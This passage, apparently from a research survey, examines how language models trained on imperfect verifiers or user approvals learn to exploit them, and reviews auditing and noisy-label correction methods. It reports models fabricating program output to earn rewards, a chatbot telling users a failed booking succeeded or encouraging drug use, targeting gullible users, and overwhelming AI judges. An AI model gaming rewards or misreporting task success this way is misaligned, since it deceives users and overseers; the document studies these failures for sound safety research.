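When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly worked through the sum as usual. Once nearly every answer earned a reward, training no longer pushed them toward accuracy, so they stopped improving. When the trigger word was "python", they learned a way of answering along with the word that was useless for arithmetic. They wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up its output.

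Egashira and colleagues measured this link between a trigger and accuracy. Their conditional advantage is the average advantage, according to an accurate verifier, of the answers that contain the trigger. It is negative if those answers tend to be worse than the others. They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase:

- "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model began to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem, and its accuracy fell to 2%.
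- "let me verify" was about as bad a sign (−0.14), but only 5.9% of answers contained it. The model learned to do the sums correctly without the phrase and reached 89%.
- "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of answers and was a good sign (0.27). Accuracy leveled off at 68%.

A trigger therefore did the most harm when it was common at the start and associated with wrong answers. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier initially approved very few wrong answers, so measuring J before training would not have revealed the danger. Another test rewarded near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward but produced worse models than rewarding near misses on both sides.

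A model also can't learn to exploit a flaw that its outputs never trigger. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training, and the flaw did no damage.

They also made the "python" flaw less reliable. When the verifier rewarded 80% of wrong answers containing the word, the models learned much more slowly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the flaw and did almost as well as with an accurate verifier. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for every correct answer.

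With d = 0.8, users approve 50% of the wrong outputs that contain a trigger if they check 62.5% of them, and 80% if they check 25%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the arithmetic was easy enough for the models to learn. If correct answers were very rare, a trick that worked only half the time might still be the best way to earn a reward.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

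In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which seems to contradict these results, Plesner and colleagues chose anew which rewards to flip each time the model returned to a question, so a faulty function that earned a reward in one round would probably be rejected in the next. They state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. If most users overlook the missing last day, however, the faulty function earns a reward every time.

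They also trained Qwen3 8B with other language models as judges, whose mistakes need not be random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, not far below the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early on and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Its final score was still well above its starting score of 0.487. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not establish that the model had learned to exploit the weaker judge.

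Some persistent errors stay harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which software tests let some incorrect programs pass. The flaw raised the model's rewards during training but had almost no effect on its accuracy on new problems. Across 800 training steps, the model did not produce more of the incorrect programs that passed, so it apparently did not learn a general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

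In other cases, models did find errors they could exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test of AI agents, describes a training run in which a language model judged an agent. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to approve failures. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of another model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:" because its judge tended to approve anything that began that way. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that realistic bugs in verifiers for mathematics, coding and tool use cause whole groups of wrong answers to earn rewards, and that several search and training methods find these answers.

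Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. The large differences in the arithmetic experiment fit that conclusion, but the survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### When people supply the reward

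The best-known experiment with human evaluators is by Wen and colleagues (2024). As described earlier, their models became much better at getting wrong answers approved but hardly better at the tasks. The models learned to exploit people's weaknesses through an ordinary training method, without a planted flaw like the one Egashira and colleagues used. This makes the experiment the strongest evidence that human judgment contains errors a model can learn to trigger. Because the evaluators were trying to check the answers, the result is evidence about low d, and a user who never checks should be even easier to satisfy.

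Also in 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by a second language model, which rated each conversation. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth, then trained the chatbots on both groups. In one scenario, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use.

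The booking scenario closely resembles a false approval. The simulated user couldn't see that the booking had failed, so it rated the conversation highly. Real customers would find out when no ticket arrived, but the company might already have recorded their approval by then.

The researchers also mixed in users who did not reward this behavior. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. The models were small and are now outdated, and the simulated users were designed to be gullible, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real approvals would have this effect. It does show that a model can learn from a small group of users without the average approval revealing it.

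Later work has mostly used AI judges in place of people. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers gave judges eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases with a weaker connection to the task took longer to exploit. In a medical experiment with a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. It showed no such trend with a stronger judge.

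### What makes a user skip the check

Unchecked approvals can resemble any of these kinds of error, depending on why the user didn't check.

If a programmer stops reading code because they are tired or have a meeting, and the assistant has no information about this, the errors are close to random. The model can't learn to influence when the programmer has a meeting, so J should be a reasonable guide. The main drawback is slower learning.

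If users rarely check a certain kind of task, such as code that handles dates, the model repeatedly earns approval for the same mistakes on those tasks. These errors are active and persistent, so collecting more approvals won't remove them. The model can't exploit the lack of checking by choosing these tasks, because users decide what to ask. The experiments suggest a moderate loss of accuracy overall, but the loss on date-handling code could be much larger than the average.

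The most serious case is when the output discourages checking. A model can learn to write in a confident tone or to omit the intermediate steps that would reveal a mistake. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in assertive answers, though not necessarily because they didn't check.

The fluent style in the earlier example has a conditional advantage of about −0.13 by Egashira and colleagues' measure, assuming large groups of answers split evenly between the fluent and careful styles. That matches the advantage of the phrase that made their model collapse, and the fluent style is far more common than that phrase. This doesn't mean that accuracy would fall to 2%, since a fluent answer can still be correct 88% of the time, but the style has both properties that made a trigger dangerous in their experiment.

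A model can also use information about the user. If people check less late in a long session, and the model can see the session's length, it could learn to work carefully early on and less carefully later. No experiment has tested this with real users, but the chatbot that singled out 2% of its simulated users learned a similar distinction.

As users check less, a harmless weakness in the approval signal could become worth exploiting. In the main worked example, the share of wrong outputs that users approve rises from 36% to 92% as checking declines. In the arithmetic experiment, a trigger was not worth learning when it worked half the time, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it worked every time. A developer who tested the approval signal while users were still careful could therefore conclude that it was safe to train on, when it might no longer be safe a year later.

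## Tests of ways to detect and correct the errors

A developer can't tell from approvals alone whether an assistant has improved or its users have become less careful. Suppose users reject 10% of outputs one year and 5% the next. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the main worked example, users may have gone from checking 80% of outputs to 40%, while the assistant still gets 10% wrong. Or they may still check 80%, while the assistant's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1.7%. In the first case 7.2% of the approved outputs are wrong, and in the second 0.6%.

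Collecting more approvals doesn't help tell the two explanations apart, because both predict the same approvals. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a similar result for calibration error (the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) when the labels come from a single annotator with unknown error rates. The proof gives two situations that produce the same pattern of labels, although the true gap is 1/8 in one and 5/32 in the other. To tell such cases apart, a developer needs other information, such as independent labels for some of the outputs.

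### Auditing a random sample

Suppose users receive 10,000 outputs, check 10% of them and approve 9,875. The developer picks 1,000 of the approved outputs at random and sends the tasks to experts, who work out each answer before they look at the output. The experts find 93 wrong outputs, so the estimated error rate among approved outputs is 9.3%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. The assistant is therefore much less accurate than its 1.25% rejection rate suggests.

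The audit lets the developer report a corrected error rate, or count each approval as a 90.7% chance of a correct output instead of a certainty. But about 825 of the 8,875 unaudited approvals are wrong, and the audit doesn't identify which. Lowering the reward for every approval by the same amount doesn't change which outputs the model learns to prefer.

An audit can also reveal a pattern in the errors if the developer knows which outputs to compare. In the earlier example of two styles, experts who judged 500 approved outputs of each would find about 58 errors in the fluent ones and 16 in the careful ones, and the developer could adjust the rewards accordingly. A random audit gives a less precise error rate for rare tasks. If 1% of outputs are functions that handle dates, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. If four of those ten are wrong, the true error rate for date functions could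 be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

The experts' own detection rate matters too. If they notice only 80% of errors, the 93 they found imply about 116.

### Auditing only what someone disputed

Experts' time is expensive, so a developer may have them check only the outputs that somebody has already questioned. Checking only those outputs makes users appear to catch every error, as the earlier example of 125 rejections showed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a medical example in which doctors also check a few of the cases that raised no suspicion. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5.

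Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, and at that rate there would be about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. The group with abnormal scans has about 67, so the scan would catch only 57% of all cancers. This estimate depends heavily on the small number of cancers found among the 40. If doctors had found 2, the estimate would be 77%, and if they had found 8, it would be 45%.

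Some researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers generally advise against this because it gives biased estimates. The method misses patients for whom both tests are wrong.

The same gap exists in a method for labeling training data. In Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues' *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They send people the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, and automatically reverse the labels it contradicts most strongly. On two datasets, this made the labels about as accurate as full human labeling, with 6–7% of the human work. People check less than 0.1% of the data where the reward model and the labels confidently agree, which is where an error shared by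 both models would be. The results suggest there were few such errors in these datasets, but the researchers could only know this because they already had human labels for all the data.

### Planting errors

A developer can also insert outputs that are known to be wrong and count how many of them users reject. This measures vd, the chance that a user both checks an error and notices it. If the developer also knows vg, how often users reject outputs that are known to be correct, they can calculate the assistant's error rate with the earlier formula without knowing v separately.

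However, the planted errors have to be as hard to notice as the real ones. If users check 10% of outputs and the planted errors are obvious to anyone who checks, users reject 10% of the planted errors instead of 8%, and the formula gives an error rate of 7.9% for the assistant instead of the true 10%.

Airports have for years used threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain officers whose hit rate is too low. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reported an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

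They also asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. The officers considered 34% unrealistic, for example because an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. Officers who learn to spot the fakes could have a high hit rate and still miss real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues nevertheless think the method serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

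Realistic errors are at least as hard to plant in text. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them too easily for the test to be useful. Making better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The missing last day in the sales function is also an error of omission, so a test that planted only wrong numbers would reveal little about how well checkers catch errors like it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at three levels of severity and included clean copies to count false alarms, but notes that its errors may not match the mix found in real papers.

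Screening the planted errors can also bias the result. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of the 34 scores they had altered in their experiment with teaching videos, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. Those may have been the hardest errors to catch. If so, 44% overstates the share of all 34 that the experts would have caught.

Planting errors can also make people more careful. Airports plant fake threats partly for this reason, since people miss more threats when threats are rare, and officers otherwise get little feedback. The Berlin students who had seen the diagnostic aid fail once were more careful afterwards. A coding tool that planted an error and then revealed it might therefore raise v as well as measure it. The tool would have to remove the error reliably, because at v = 0.1 most users would have accepted it into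 their code.

### Asking before the answer appears

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers give their own answer before seeing the agent's, so that they can't copy it. A programmer won't write a whole function just to check one, but could state the sales total they expect for a short date range with a sale on its last day. The faulty function would give a different total.

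In the experiment with teaching videos, the average distance between the experts' scores and the answer key fell by 0.14 points, from 0.87 to 0.73, after the experts saw the AI's scores. But a researcher had used the AI's comments when compiling that key. When Dong and colleagues built keys only from the scores the experts gave before seeing the AI's, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Up to about two-thirds of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from the AI's influence on the key.

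Answers given first can still be wrong, as the experts' mistake about DNA replication showed. Experts also often disagree on matters of judgment, so a developer would need several such answers for each of these tasks. This makes the method better suited to a small random sample than to everyday use.

### Looking for signs of checking

A developer could give more weight to approvals from users who seem to have checked the output, for instance because they opened the changed code, spent time on it or ran tests. In the main example, if the developer could identify checked outputs perfectly, only 2.3% of checked approvals would be wrong, compared with 9.3% of all approvals. The gain is much smaller if people are bad at spotting errors. With the teaching experts' rates (d = 0.44 and g = 0.10), 6.5% of checked approvals would be wrong.

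Logs also leave out some kinds of checking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspect the changes an agent makes to the code, and 63% said they compare its output with the requirements. A code editor can record that someone opened the changes, but not that they thought about the requirements while reading.

The best evidence that such signs help predict errors comes from paid annotators. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) studied people who rated search results for music, apps and videos. A model that used their past accuracy, the kind of task, the context of the session and how they completed the task predicted their errors considerably better than chance. The researchers used the predictions to choose which labels to audit, but experts still made the final judgment. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead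 built annotators' knowledge and judgment into the preference model, which gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

Neither study tested labels made by people who had approved a model's own mistakes. In the Berlin experiment, most of the students who missed the first wrong diagnosis would still have looked careful by such signs.

Test results are a better sign of whether code is correct than the time a user spent checking it, because a test can fail whether or not anyone is paying attention. But if the assistant also wrote the tests, it may have made the same mistake about the last day in both the code and the tests.

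People also don't check a typical sample of outputs. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how models learn from people's corrections to images, points out that a standard model of annotator errors doesn't account for which regions people choose to mark. If programmers rarely check date functions, a developer who keeps only checked approvals will have few labels for them.

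### Waiting to see what happens

A developer could check later whether approved code is still in the codebase. This needs no extra work from users and would catch errors that programmers find after approval.

Survival is difficult to measure, though. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines that people and coding agents had added to 215 open-source projects, and ran 88 versions of the analysis. They compared code from Devin, an agent that works autonomously, with human code in 22 ways across projects. Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of these comparisons when they treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Within projects, they found no difference. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended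 to last longer than human code.

A change is also not necessarily a correction. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same projects, a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether someone would change the agent's code than the code itself was. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes. Rahman and colleagues found that such results depend on how researchers define a correction. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgments of why someone had changed the code (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while language models did much better (0.69 to 0.72).

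These studies compare agents with people, not correct code with wrong code, so they don't show how well selecting code that survives would remove wrong approvals. As a hypothetical example, suppose that within three months, programmers change 40% of the wrong functions they had approved and 20% of the correct ones. If the developer trains only on the unchanged functions, the share of wrong ones falls from 9.3% to 7.2%. Most of the remaining errors would be ones that nobody notices.

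Sending only rejected code to experts, and judging the rest by whether it survives, could make users' checks look more accurate than they are. Medical researchers used a similar method in a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 74 never had the standard test, so the researchers relied on the absence of a clot during follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan look more accurate than it is.

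### Training that allows for wrong labels

Statistical repairs try to reduce the damage without finding out which labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues, who estimate a separate chance of error for each preference label, build that estimate into the training loss. If p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference and ε is the estimated chance that someone recorded it the wrong way round,

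loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

When ε is above one half, training pushes the model toward the opposite preference. The method learns ε from how long the responses are, how predictable their text is to the model, and how strongly the model prefers one over the other.

Fitting ε to the data works against the method when the model shares the mistake. Suppose a label is wrong but the model is 95% sure it is right. The loss is only 0.05 if ε is 0, but rises to 1.97 if ε is 0.9, which is closer to the truth. Fitting ε therefore favors treating the label as correct. Xu and colleagues start with a warm-up period because models usually learn general patterns before they memorize errors, but a mistake that the model makes consistently is also a general pattern, so it can be learned during the warm-up.

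Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume one error rate for all labels and prove that their loss can recover the true preferences as long as the assumed rate is at least the real one and both are below one half. Their loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, on the assumption that these are probably wrong. This is reasonable for random errors, but if the assumed error rate is 20% and the model is 98% sure of a wrong preference, an expert's correct label has only about a twentieth of the influence it would have in ordinary training.

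Both repairs use the model's own predictions to judge the labels, as did the noise detectors that performed poorly on model-made errors in simulations by Adam and colleagues. The repairs' assumptions don't cover cases where the model and the label are both wrong.

### Comparing several unreliable judges

Another approach estimates each annotator's reliability from how often annotators agree with one another. The best-known version, the Dawid–Skene model, gives each annotator their own error rates and assumes that, for items with the same true answer, annotators make mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that researchers first showed how to recover the error rates from the joint answers of three annotators, and later from those of pairs under extra conditions.

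The assumption fails if users tend to miss the same errors. When three programmers all approve the function with the missing day, their agreement raises the model's estimates that the function is correct and that all three are reliable. Adding an AI judge doesn't help if it makes the same mistake as the assistant.

A more basic obstacle is that usually only one programmer sees a given suggestion, so the AI company has no second judgment to compare with the first. To get one, it would have to show the same output to several people, and it might as well pay for an audit instead.

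### Replacing labels with the majority answer

Yang and colleagues tested a repair method on the model's own mistakes. During training, the method tracks the model's most common answer to each mathematics problem. It replaces the original label with this answer if the answer's share has been rising over the rounds of training and it has usually been the most common answer in earlier rounds.

The table gives average scores on the six mathematics tests described earlier for the case where the wrong labels were answers the model had just given. The model scored 24.8 before training.

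| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The repair helped at every level, by an average of 3.9 points, though at 90% the model barely recovered its starting score. In the run with half the labels wrong, more than 90% of the majority answers the method chose as labels were correct. Some older methods lowered the score. Keeping only the examples with a small training loss, a common way to filter out bad labels, cut it from 35.5 to 18.1. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that the model's answers to an example are all correct or all wrong, so it learns little from that example.

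These results are encouraging, but the method depends on the majority answer becoming correct. Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one on the label. It also sets a limit on the share of wrong labels:

limit = γC ÷ (γC + W)

C and W are how strongly correct and wrong labels push the model on average, and γ measures how much learning from correctly labeled problems helps with mislabeled ones. If C and W are equal, the limit is 50% when γ = 1 but 20% when γ = 0.25. Beyond the limit, the model learns the wrong answers. Errors that cluster in one kind of task, such as date functions, should lower γ for that kind of task.

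The method can also entrench a mistake that the model usually makes. Suppose the assistant leaves out the last day 60% of the time and writes a correct function the other 40%. A majority of attempts are then faulty in 59% of sets of eight and 93% of sets of 64, so more attempts make the wrong answer look more certain. If users approve the faulty function, training also makes it more common, and the faulty function then meets both conditions for replacing a label. The method would keep the false approvals and could even overwrite an expert's correct label. The experiment doesn't test this case well, because it used wrong answers that the model sometimes gave, not specifically the ones it gave most often.

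### Getting people to check more

The other approach is to improve the approvals. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice than ordinary explanations did. Participants often found the most effective steps the most frustrating.

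Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this on AI plans. People may be more willing to question plans than single actions, judging by how many plans Claude Code users reject. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the result, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some answered both kinds, and some answered none.

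People given questions about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people given "what if" questions accepted it most often. The reported effect size implies a gap of at most 19 percentage points between these two groups. Neither group differed significantly from people given no questions, so the experiment shows that assumption questions work better than "what if" questions, but doesn't show that either works better than no questions. An adjusted analysis associates the assumption questions with less accurate judgments, but this may be a coding error, since the same analysis also reverses the raw finding that people did worse on tasks with planted errors.

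The questions did not measurably increase mental effort. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though they worked less well, so a company that chose by user ratings would probably pick the less effective questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about judging such steps by satisfaction scores. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past these steps, and that a step meant to encourage thought may discourage it if the deadline stays the same.

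Kunz and Le found in experiments that holding people responsible for the result made them more willing to check AI outputs. But more checking does little to help people who can't recognize the errors.
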